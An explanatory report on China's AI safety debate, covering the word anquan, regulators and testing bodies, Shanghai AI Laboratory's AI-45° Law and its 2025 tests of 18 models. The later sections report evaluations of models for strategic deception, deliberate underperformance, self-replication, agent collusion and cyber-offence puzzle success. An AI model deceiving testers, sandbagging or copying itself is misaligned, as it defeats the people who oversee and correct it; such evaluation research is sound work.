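# China's AI safety debate: how Shanghai AI Laboratory, officials and state media weigh safety against the speed of development

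## The words, the institutions and the official press

Chinese scientists, laboratory directors, officials and state media are debating the dangers of artificial intelligence and how fast the country should develop it while those dangers remain. Nearly all of them say that AI must be safe, but they disagree about what the danger is and what to do when a safeguard would slow development.

Leading Chinese computer scientists first voiced public concern about AI safety in about 2020, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory, and his co-authors warned that a machine able to improve itself repeatedly could far surpass human intelligence, with catastrophic results unless people prepared countermeasures. Such warnings became more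 frequent after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping included the principle that AI must always remain under human control in China's Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2024, at a meeting called the Third Plenum, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. According to Sheehan, these leaders have worried throughout at least as much about falling further behind the United States.

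### Anquan: safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) in these texts can mean either "safety" or "security", so a translator has to choose between them. In English, "safety" usually concerns accidents and malfunctions, including loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. "Security" concerns enemies such as hackers and spies, and threats to the state.

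In February 2024, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI standards, issued rules for testing chatbots and other generative AI. The title contains the phrase 安全基本要求, in which 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". The Chinese drafters' own English version has "basic security requirements", but translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. They explained in a note that the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, and only secondarily deliberate abuse or sabotage.

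That reason covers only part of the document. Its list of more than 30 risks includes biased algorithms, leaks of personal data and breaches of copyright, which regulators elsewhere would recognise, but also wrong answers about China's political system and history. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, discusses this second group. The project examined the March 2025 national standard on the same subject. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it at least monthly, and guard against 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. The project also asked three Chinese chatbots a question about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek returned stock statements about government policy, while Alibaba's recommended some programmes along with official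 initiatives. The project concluded from this that AI safety in China puts the regime's political security first, and that a shared vocabulary has misled Western researchers who see the two countries converging.

Sheehan reached a different result from a different text, the Third Plenum decision. Its clause on AI appears in a passage about public safety, after food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, while generative AI's effect on online content is covered elsewhere in the document. *Anquan* in that clause is therefore very unlikely to mean censorship, but Sheehan could not establish which dangers the leadership had in mind. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns what a regulator tests before a chatbot goes on sale and the other concerns what the Party leadership wants to build. The chatbot answers are good evidence of political filtering but weak evidence about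 whether Chinese institutions also take loss of control seriously.

The meaning of a stock phrase can depend on its context. Senior leaders have promised for years to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan judged from the context that they mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control of the technology. In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used almost the same words while calling for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

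### Development and security

Guo added that Beijing gives equal emphasis to AI development and security. This is a version of the official formula 统筹发展与安全, usually translated as "coordinate development and security". The verb, *tongchou*, means to plan several things as a whole. Officials apply the formula well beyond AI, and almost no one in the Chinese debate argues against it.

The formula does not say whether development or security should give way when the two conflict, and people have used it to support different emphases. In 2023 regulators circulated a restrictive draft of China's rules on generative AI, then issued a final version calling for equal emphasis on development and security, so the formula marked a loosening there. A guide to standards for the AI industry, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南* (2024), expanded it to "high-quality development and high-level security" and, in the same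 sentence, set the goal of seizing the early opportunities in the industry. A related Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," goes further and gives anyone who accepts it a reason to regard a slowdown as dangerous in itself.

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, reads the formula as a condition on every step of development. In July 2026 he told reporters that people used to see development and security as a tug-of-war, but that he compares them to climbing a mountain, where the climber must not ignore risk to reach the summit or stand still to stay safe. Fan and Jiang (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, also report that he praised the formula's rare consistency over the years and contrasted it with the swings between America's two parties and the disagreements within Europe. The wording has been consistent, but it is easier to keep because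 it leaves open the hard trade-off between development and security. Zhou's laboratory has tried to address that trade-off with its AI-45° Law, the principle that safety and capability should rise at the same rate.

### Who makes the rules and who runs the tests

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main internet and AI regulator and its chief online censor. Companies need its review before they can offer generative AI to the public, so, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) points out, the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever kept a model off the market as too dangerous. The CAC answers to the Party, but sources disagree on its exact place in the hierarchy. China Media Project puts it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, whereas the Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of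 a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020) treats it as the same body as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

TC260, in full the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, turns broad rules into technical requirements. Its chair is Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, according to the conference agenda from SESEC (2026), which follows Chinese standards for European industry. TC260 also wrote China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide to AI risks. In March 2026 it set up a ninth working group, on AI, under Zhou Bowen. The translation problem recurs in the group's name, which is "AI Safety Working Group" in English-language reporting from Beijing and "WG9 (AI Security)" in SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). The group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services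 and Siemens.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute funded by the city of Shanghai, possibly with national money as well. The city launched it in 2020 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, who died in late 2023, had founded SenseTime, a computer-vision company that the United States later sanctioned over surveillance in Xinjiang. Zhou took over in April 2024, according to the dates on Tsinghua University's page *Bowen Zhou*. He had spent more than 14 years at IBM, where he became chief scientist of the Watson Group, and four at the online retailer JD.com, where he ran the cloud and AI business. He then founded his own company, Frontis.ai, in 2021.

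The Laboratory's stated purpose is to support China's AI industry and produce original research. Elmgren and Guest noted that this purpose does not include safety, although the Laboratory's researchers have built several well-known safety tests. MERICS, in *Profile: Shanghai AI Lab*, described Zhou as a proponent of both artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and strong guardrails around it. In February 2026 the Laboratory released a scientific model with one trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The Laboratory builds large models, tests other developers' models, and supplies the chair of the group that writes the standards. This gives it unusual technical knowledge for a standard-setter, but also an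 interest in rules that leave room for building. "Safety is not a brake on AI innovation," Zhou said in TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026). Other AI developers also help write the rules. The drafters of TC260's 2024 rules on generative AI included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

A second tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is closer to the government: it is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has evaluated AI products for outside companies since 2018, and it manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, through which it can reach most large developers. In February 2026 CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only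 some of these additions. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, which makes them hard to use as a check on any particular company.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works for Beijing's municipal government and appears to run safety tests on Chinese models. Its dean is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who studies brain-inspired AI and ethics. The World Internet Conference (2026) still listed him as dean in March 2026. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

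Much of what English-speaking readers know about this debate comes through Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Journalists often consult its founder, Brian Tse, as in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The details above on TC260's working group and CAICT's benchmark come from its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Elmgren and Guest used Concordia's publications as a starting point for their survey, and MERICS relied on it for the claim that the Laboratory leads technical safety research. Concordia also takes part in the debate. It wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks with Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025, and it convenes Chinese and foreign experts. Its reports are detailed and often frank about gaps, but when three English sources make the same judgement, all three may be relying on Concordia.

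### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States founded government AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models. China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, is the first full account of the association and is based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

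Singer and colleagues found that the Chinese body's main function is to represent China in talks abroad, including talks with other countries' institutes. Unlike the British and American bodies, it did not appear equipped to test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, on its own. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues explained the network as a political choice. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become the national institute, and a network spared the government from choosing between them. One member, an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, had little record in AI. Its inclusion puzzled Singer and colleagues, who suggested that it might be there to speak for development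 among the safety specialists.

CnAISDA had no evident staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had begun with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time employees. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its exact tie to the government was unclear. Singer and colleagues thought officials probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions, but they did not doubt the sincerity of the people involved. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, had told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

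The association's name follows the development-and-security formula, but the English version puts "safety" before "development" while the Chinese version reverses the order. Singer and colleagues cautiously suggested that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. The bilingual statement from the Paris launch has a similar discrepancy. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Small differences like these may result from hurried translation and support few conclusions, but they are a reason to compare both versions before quoting a Chinese commitment.

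By the autumn of 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed the government's backing for CnAISDA. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article by the same three authors in AI Frontiers, still found no dedicated staff or budget. In July 2026 CnAISDA brought more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants to a closed-door discussion of testing and standards, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), a report by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. The research presented there came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the member institutions evidently still do the technical work.

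### How to read the official press

Chinese officials and experts often set out their views in Party or state publications. Foreign reports tend to call all of these "state media", although they differ a good deal in authority.

*China Cyberspace* (中国网信) is the CAC's official magazine, in which ministers and invited experts publish articles under their own names. English-language journalists translate its title in different ways or leave it out. Liu called it *China Internet and Information* in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*, a South China Morning Post report on a 2023 article in the magazine by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin. Chen's article was about the exposure of power, transport and financial networks to attack. He wrote for the magazine again in September 2025. According to Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*,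 he described confrontation as the essence of cybersecurity and listed political infiltration, espionage and terrorism among the threats to China. In both articles *anquan* means protection from enemies. The magazine's 2026 articles by Chen, on AI as a danger to political security, and by Zhou Bowen, on building safety into AI from the start, use the same word for rather different worries.

A serving minister is unlikely to publish in a regulator's magazine as a private person, so it is reasonable to read Chen's articles as his ministry's outlook. An invited scientist speaks with less authority. Neither kind of article creates a rule or obliges the CAC to do anything, and publication in the magazine shows only that an argument is permitted. Policy is found in Party decisions, regulations and mandatory standards, while Xi's speeches indicate its general direction.

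*People's Daily* and *Qiushi* rank higher because both belong to the Party's Central Committee. *People's Daily* is its newspaper, and *Qiushi* is its journal of theory, where the Party often prints the text of Xi's speeches. The type of article matters as much as the publication. An unsigned editorial in *People's Daily* represents the leadership's position, unlike an interview or a guest column. After the Third Plenum, for example, the Party's official explainer connected AI with risks to jobs, privacy and international norms. A provincial official from Jiangsu made the more explicit call for research on "frontier safety technology" in a *People's Daily* opinion piece. Foreign analysts reasonably cited the piece as a sign that the subject had become acceptable, though it was one official's reading of the plenum's decision.

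*China Daily* is the state's English-language newspaper and writes largely for foreigners. *Global Times* is a tabloid with a combative, nationalist tone that *People's Daily* publishes in Chinese and English. Their editorials help show how Beijing wants to present a dispute, but they are poor evidence of what a regulator will do next. In September 2026, both papers attacked American proposals for an AI slowdown. The Foreign Ministry responded separately through its spokesman, and his statements, rather than the editorials, record the government's position.

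## The Laboratory's 2024 proposal: safety and capability should rise together

Zhou Bowen presented the AI-45° Law at the World AI Conference in July 2024. In December he and three colleagues set it out in a short position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The word "law" is a little misleading. AI's scaling laws are regularities that researchers have measured, but the AI-45° Law is a recommendation, which Yang and colleagues called a "guiding principle".

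They called the current state of the field "crippled AI". Developers usually add safeguards after they build a model and someone finds a weakness in it. Red teams, who attack a model to expose its faults, find particular weaknesses but cannot cover every threat. People can remove or alter watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. Guardrails placed around a finished model often make it less useful. In his July speech, Zhou blamed the imbalance on investment. He said safety research trailed far behind in talent, computing power, commercial incentive and organisation, according to the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (2024).

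### The plane and the line

Zhou's diagram has capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, and a 45° line marks where the two are equal. Yang and colleagues wrote that capability and safety should ideally improve at the same rate, and that the field's actual path runs well below the line. They allowed some flexibility "within a defined range" but did not define the range.

A model is on the line when its safety equals its capability, but the two improve at the same rate whenever they rise by equal amounts. Suppose a developer starts with a capability of 60 and a safety of 40 and adds ten points to each every year. The rates are equal, but safety stays 20 points behind. A field where safety has already fallen behind must therefore improve it faster than capability until it catches up, which is a stronger demand than "the same rate" suggests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*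 (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that a constant gap between capability and control may already be unsafe, while a widening one may still leave an adequate margin.

The 2024 paper describes the dangers of lying below the line but not of lying above it. In his speech, Zhou accepted short-term fluctuations but said that development should not stay below 45° for long, or above it for long, because staying above it would hold back progress and industrial use. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the Laboratory's follow-up paper, which Zhou also co-wrote, covers both risks. It says that persistent dips below the line raise the risk of "catastrophic misalignment", in which a powerful system acts against human intentions with disastrous results, while rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation".

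Yang and colleagues placed what they called red lines in the lower right of the plane, where capability is high and safety is low. Crossing a red line could have irreversible and catastrophic results. They took five of these lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists: AI that replicates or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, helps develop weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people.

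A yellow line is an earlier warning threshold. Models below it would need only basic testing, and those beyond it more rigorous assurance. Yang and colleagues meant this to complement company policies such as Anthropic's. They called for scientific agreement on where the thresholds should be but proposed no values of their own.

The definition of the yellow line has since changed. In 2024 it depended on capability alone, so a model that became capable enough would cross it however good its safeguards were. Sun and colleagues redefined it as a warning that capability has begun to outpace safety. A very capable, well-protected model would therefore call for closer scrutiny under the first definition but might not under the second.

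### The Causal Ladder

The line gives developers a direction, and Yang and colleagues proposed a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a method for following it. They borrowed the idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranked causal questions on three levels: which things occur together, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

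The first layer, approximate alignment, corresponds to Pearl's first step. Developers fit a model to human values by training it on data. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model good answers to imitate, and in machine unlearning, they try to remove the influence of particular data, such as private information or errors. The alignment is approximate because the model learns patterns from examples, and those patterns may fail in situations the examples did not cover.

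At the second layer, people can inspect a model's reasoning and change it. Yang and colleagues wanted future models whose every reasoning step people could trace and verify, with operators able to step in while the model runs. They put several lines of research here:

- Learning from feedback, in which people or other AI systems judge a model's answers and developers train it on the judgements.
- Scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided.
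- Mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers alter a model's internal features or weights and observe how its behaviour changes.
- Controllable generation, which holds the output to stated or unstated requirements, such as a style or the absence of abuse.

In the third, "reflectable" layer, a model would examine its own decisions, work out what a different choice would have led to, and correct itself. The research includes value reflection, in which a system reasons about its actions and the values behind them; world models, which represent how the system's actions affect its surroundings; and counterfactual interpretability, which looks for the causes of a decision by identifying what would have changed it. Yang and colleagues also wanted groups of models to check one another in this way.

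A second scale describes what people could trust a system to do. It has five levels: perceiving accurately, reasoning in a way that others can check, making decisions in line with human values, acting autonomously within limits, and working with people and other AI systems. Higher levels depend more on the reflectable layer. Yang and colleagues judged that most models at the time were still at the perception level. They placed OpenAI's o1-preview at the reasoning level, with a basic form of the reflectable layer, because it reviewed safety policies as it reasoned.

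The governance measures take up only four short paragraphs. Yang and colleagues called for oversight of AI systems from development to retirement, and for a role for governments, companies, academics and civil society. They also wanted governance to serve social well-being, and countries to treat AI safety as a global public good, one that benefits them all. They mostly described the difficulties in each area, and none of the measures specifies who would decide that a model had crossed a line or what would happen to its developer.

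*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior Chinese researchers, questions how the ladder sorts techniques. The ladder puts machine unlearning on the first layer and learning from human feedback on the second, although both often work by fine-tuning a model away from bad behaviour. Scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability are also research goals more than finished tools. The essayist concluded that the ladder points to useful areas of research but doesn't give a detailed plan for making AGI safe. The essayist also credited Zhou with supporting one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China.

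The Laboratory has itself changed how it sorts techniques into layers. In July 2024 Zhou put techniques for aligning models with human preferences on the first layer. The December paper put learning from human feedback, the best-known of these techniques, on the second. In 2025 Sun and colleagues moved it back to the first and extended the ladder to five levels by dividing reflection into three: imitating safe behaviour, adapting continually to new threats, and proving mathematically that safety guarantees hold. These changes make it hard to treat a model's position on the ladder as a measure of how safe it is, though they do not make the techniques any less useful.

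### Whether the two axes share a scale

The 45° line is meaningful only if a point of safety is worth the same as a point of capability. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing about capability and control in general, observed that there is no agreed way to measure either on a single scale, so they treated the gap between the two as conceptual shorthand.

The scale used to score safety can determine whether a model falls above or below the line. In an invented example, a developer tests a model and gives it 70 out of 100 for capability. Testers send it 1,000 harmful requests and it handles 800 safely, for a safety score of 80, which puts it ten points above the line. A second tester objects that a model with no safety training would have handled 500 of these requests safely, so she scores 500 safe answers as zero and 1,000 as 100. The same 800 safe answers now give a score of (800 − 500) ÷ (1,000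 − 500), or 60%, which puts the model ten points below the line. The table adds the developer's next model, which handles 850 requests safely.

| Invented scores | First model | Next model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Safety, first tester's scale | 80 | 85 | +5 |
| Safety, second tester's scale | 60 | 70 | +10 |

On the first scale, safety and capability rise at the same rate, as the law recommends. On the second, safety rises twice as fast. Both scales are reasonable, and both testers are working from the same answers. They can agree that the second model is safer and more capable than the first. But they need to settle on a scale before they can agree on whether the two rates were equal or which side of the line either model is on.

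The Laboratory itself used the looser sense of "both improved" in *SafeWork-R1* (2025), which reported average gains over the starting model of 46.54% on safety tests and 13.45% on general ones, and described this as achieving the law. Sun and colleagues used the stricter sense when they inferred that safety was lagging because GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 had much higher capability scores than safety scores. Subtracting scores on unrelated tests cannot establish that safety is lagging, though it may well be. Direct evidence that safeguards fail is more persuasive. Concordia AI (2024), which hosted a forum in Shanghai in July 2024, reported that a panel there, including the Laboratory's head of large-model safety, agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models were safe.

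*SDEval* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, plotted real models on the plane "under the AI 45° Law". The researchers altered the questions in existing tests so that models could not rely on remembered answers, then combined the scores, weighting each test by its number of questions. However, having more questions does not make a test more important to safety. The researchers praised Gemini 2.5 Pro for an excellent balance, although it responded safely to only about 30% of the altered questions on one safety test, while getting 87.5% right on one capability test. "Balance" here seems to mean a good standing among the other models on both axes, which is useful to know but is different from being near a fixed line.

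The choice of test matters as much as the scale. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with AI risk, published scores for DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on two safety tests. The models tied at 0.62 out of 1 in its *Indicator TrustLLM Benchmark* (2025), which covers truthfulness, fairness and privacy as well as safety in the narrow sense. In its *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), which covers operational, content, societal and legal risks, R1 scored 0.48 and Gemini 0.74. The two models would therefore appear equally safe on a chart that used the first set of scores, while Gemini would appear far safer on one that used the second.

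The axes may not be independent either. *Safetywashing* (2024), an analysis of safety tests across dozens of models, found that many of the scores closely track general capability and the computing power used in training. On such a test, a developer could move up the diagonal by building a bigger model, without doing any safety work. In the *SDEval* experiments, however, larger models were not reliably safer, and some were less safe than smaller ones in the same family. Anyone using the plane would have to choose safety tests on which scores do not improve with capability alone.

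### A reading that survives the objection

Both axes could share a unit if a developer graded capability by the dangerous things a model can do, and safety by the highest capability level that its present safeguards can handle. A model at level 3 with safeguards adequate for level 3 would then be on the line. Renumbering the levels would change both axes together, so the trick in the invented example would no longer work.

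METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had proposed a similar idea before Zhou's speech. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each developer to state what level of capability its current protections could handle, and at what point it would stop until those protections improved. For example, a developer would need security strong enough to prevent theft before building a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and reliable barriers to misuse before deploying it. METR illustrated the idea with a graph of dangerous capabilities against protective measures, which the essay on Chinese scientists suggests may have influenced Zhou's graph.

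Commitments of this kind also set out in advance what "keeping up" requires. A speaker in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described them as a roadmap of the safeguards a company needs by the time each dangerous capability arrives. Yang and colleagues' yellow lines could become such a roadmap if someone supplied the thresholds and the matching safeguards. This is the strongest version of the proposal, and their reference to Anthropic's policy suggests they had something like it in mind.

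However, it creates a difficulty for the rest of the law. If safeguards are only just adequate on the line, every model below the line is unsafe by definition, and even briefly falling below it is hard to justify. METR aimed to keep protections ahead of dangerous capabilities, which on Zhou's plane means staying above the line.

On the weakest reading of the law, developers choose their own tests and scales, so almost any of them can show that its model is balanced. The law then adds little more than a diagram to the official formula on development and security. In *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), Xinhua Silk Road, a service of the state news agency, credits the law with measuring the boundaries of security governance by scientific standards, but the position paper contains no such standard.

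### Slow down or spend more

A developer who finds safety lagging can return to the line by holding capability where it is until safety catches up, or by putting more money and people into safety while capability keeps rising. The 2024 paper does not recommend one over the other. Zhou's explanation of the imbalance supports the second option, and at the July 2024 forum he called for a better balance of investment between capability and safety. At the same forum, Wang Yingchun, the deputy director of the Laboratory's governance research centre, described the law as capabilities and safety measures advancing at a ratio of about 1:1.

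That ratio describes progress and does not imply that budgets should be equal. Two other speakers proposed budgets. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, suggested devoting 10% of AI research and development to safety, while Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one third. These figures are easier to check than a position on the plane, but a large budget may produce little safety.

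The choice depends on how productive safety research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this mathematically. In a simplified version of the model, *h* is the hazard of a finished system without any safety work, and *c* is the highest hazard society will accept. Safety knowledge, S, reduces the hazard to *h*e^(−S) at best, so S must reach at least ln(*h*/*c*) before the system is finished. If safety knowledge can grow by at most *r* a year, even at full effort, development must take at least ln(*h*/*c*) ÷ *r* years.

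Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hazard has to fall by a factor of 100. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so at *r* = 1 development takes at least 4.6 years. A developer with a three-year deadline has to miss the deadline or exceed the ceiling, and extra spending does not help if safety researchers are already working at the fastest possible rate. If better methods doubled *r*, the minimum would fall to 2.3 years, and the developer could meet the deadline and stay under the ceiling. The model leaves out much that matters, including competition between developers, but it shows that someone who prefers spending to slowing down has to believe that safety research can still go fast enough.

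Sun and colleagues added to the law an explicit condition for halting development, which the 2024 paper lacked. Under their procedure, developers start with a system that testers have verified to be within a safety margin and keep each upgrade within that margin. If the system shows red-line behaviour, or a new kind of risk makes the old margin useless, developers halt, redefine the margin and rebuild from a version that they can verify. Because the halt begins only when someone detects the danger, it protects people less well against a system that deceives its testers or does irreversible harm at the first failure.

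### Between "safety first" and "development first"

In his 2024 speech, Zhou called for technical methods that put "safety first" while sustaining long-term gains in performance. His rule is less strict than that phrase suggests, because he treats the 45° line as a centre line, allowing short departures on either side and discouraging long ones. Someone who put safety first would treat the line as a floor and refuse to go below it even briefly, despite the drawbacks of staying above it.

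By the Laboratory's own account, falling below the line risks catastrophe, while rising above it slows innovation. The first harm is so much greater that it is a reason to err on the upper side, particularly when nobody can measure the position exactly. A defender could reply that delay also does serious harm, for example by making medical advances arrive later, and many in China would add that falling behind is itself a threat to security. This reply has some force, but the Laboratory does not make it in the 2024 paper, and anyone who did would need to show that the harm from delay is comparable to an irreversible disaster.

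The AI-45° Law differs more clearly from "development first", the view that a country should build capable systems now and repair their faults as they appear. Yang and colleagues criticised that approach. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has taken a position between the two. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models, but later said that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. In Zhou's terms, when safety lags behind capability, Huang's later advice allows developers only to raise safety faster. The law also allows them to wait, although Zhou has put more weight on investment.

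The law is closest to the official formula on development and security, which Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* describes as "two hands, both strong". Zhou also argues that either one can be too strong relative to the other, and that developers should correct the imbalance before it becomes lasting.

Researchers still use the principle. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI systems that act in the physical world, applies it to machines in laboratories, power plants and natural environments, and keeps the allowance for short-term fluctuation. A chatbot's developer can often correct a bad answer the next day, but in a power plant a brief period below the line may be long enough for an irreversible accident.

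## The Laboratory's tests for severe risks in AI models

Zhou and his colleagues set red and yellow lines in 2024 but gave no numerical thresholds for them. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers on finding and controlling severe risks, and the Laboratory used it to test 18 models. The Laboratory's technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) contains the results and several numerical thresholds.

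### How a model gets its zone

The web page for Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* lists four categories of risk: misuse by malicious people, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Accidents come from an operator's error or a model's misjudgement in a setting such as a power grid. Systemic risks arise when AI spreads faster than institutions can adjust.

These categories are too broad to test, so the researchers describe each threat in three parts. The deployment environment is where the model works, including its tools and any safeguards. The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. A model that finds software flaws poses a much greater risk in the hands of a gang with anonymous servers than in a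 sealed test network, even though its capability is the same.

From these scenarios the researchers derive the red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and the yellow lines that give early warning of them. The lines divide models into three zones, each with instructions for the developer:

- Green: deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: strengthen the safeguards and control how people use the model.
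- Red: suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has fallen.

The Laboratory and Concordia issued a second version in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for open-weight models and described its six stages. A developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, assigns a zone, reduces the risk, and oversees the process through bodies such as a risk committee. In the yellow zone, the developer needs authorisation to deploy the model. It should also check users' identities, restrict the model's inputs and outputs, and monitor where people deploy it. If the risk is still too high, the developer reduces it further and evaluates the model again.

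### Eighteen models in seven areas

The 18 models in the 2025 report came from Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the United States. Thirteen were open-weight. The Laboratory reported that none of the 18 crossed a red line.

| Area | What the researchers tested | Zone, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking puzzles and simulated attacks | All green |
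| Biological and chemical risks | Laboratory troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge, refusal of harmful requests | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changes of opinion after a conversation | Most yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Honesty under pressure, deliberate underperformance | Most green, some yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Pursuit of hidden aims during AI development | All green |
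| Self-replication | An agent's ability to copy itself to other machines | Most green, some yellow |
| Collusion | Fraud by groups of AI agents | No zone |

The yellow results for deception and self-replication came from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

In one of the two cyber tests, each model worked as an agent, using software tools on its own. For each puzzle, it had to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The 40 puzzles came from CyBench, an existing collection of professional-level competition tasks. Each model attempted each puzzle once and could submit up to three answers. DeepSeek-R1 solved the most, with 10 puzzles (25%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini each solved nine (22.5%).

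The models' scores differed much less on written questions about cybersecurity. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.8% on one set, not far behind DeepSeek-R1's 94.6%, but solved only one of the 40 puzzles. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the puzzle score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from 5% to 17.5%. Nearly all the puzzles that models solved had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes or less. Two exceptions had taken 42 and 132 minutes.

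The Laboratory computed a model's safety score on this test as one minus its success rate. A developer could raise the score by training the model to refuse to carry out attacks or by making it worse at computer security, and the score would not distinguish between the two. The Laboratory also reported that newer models had lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, and took this as a sign that capability may be outpacing safety. In the cyber test, at least, part of that decline follows from the definition, because a model that gets better at hacking gets a lower safety score even if nothing else about it changes.

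The biological and chemical scores combine knowledge with behaviour. On a test of finding errors in biological laboratory procedures, o4-mini scored 45.1%, against 38.4% for human experts. Many models also answered harmful chemistry questions that they should have refused. The researchers set the yellow line for chemical knowledge at 51.3, the average of five scores out of 100, and most models scored below it. Three of the five scores are 100 minus the expert level on a knowledge test. This gives 56.7 for a test of hazardous chemistry, on which experts got 43.3%, and 20 each for two tests with a provisional expert level of 80%. The other two scores are minimum refusal rates of 80% on harmful requests.

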